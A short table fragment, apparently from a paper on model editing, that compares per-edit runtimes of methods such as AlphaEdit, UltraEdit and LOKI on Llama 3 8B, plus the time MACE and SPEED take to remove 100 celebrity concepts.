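| AlphaEdit, LLaMA-3-8B, 3,000 ZsRE edits | – | 12.3 s per edit |
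| LocFT-BF, same edits | – | 0.27 s per edit |
| UltraEdit, same edits | – | 0.22 s per edit |
| AlphaEdit, Llama3-8B: full search / early stopping | – | 9.44 s / 3.43 s per edit |
| LOKI, Llama 3 8B, single edits | H200 | 17.6 s per edit |
| Removing 100 celebrities: MACE / SPEED | – | 1,736 s / 5.0 s |
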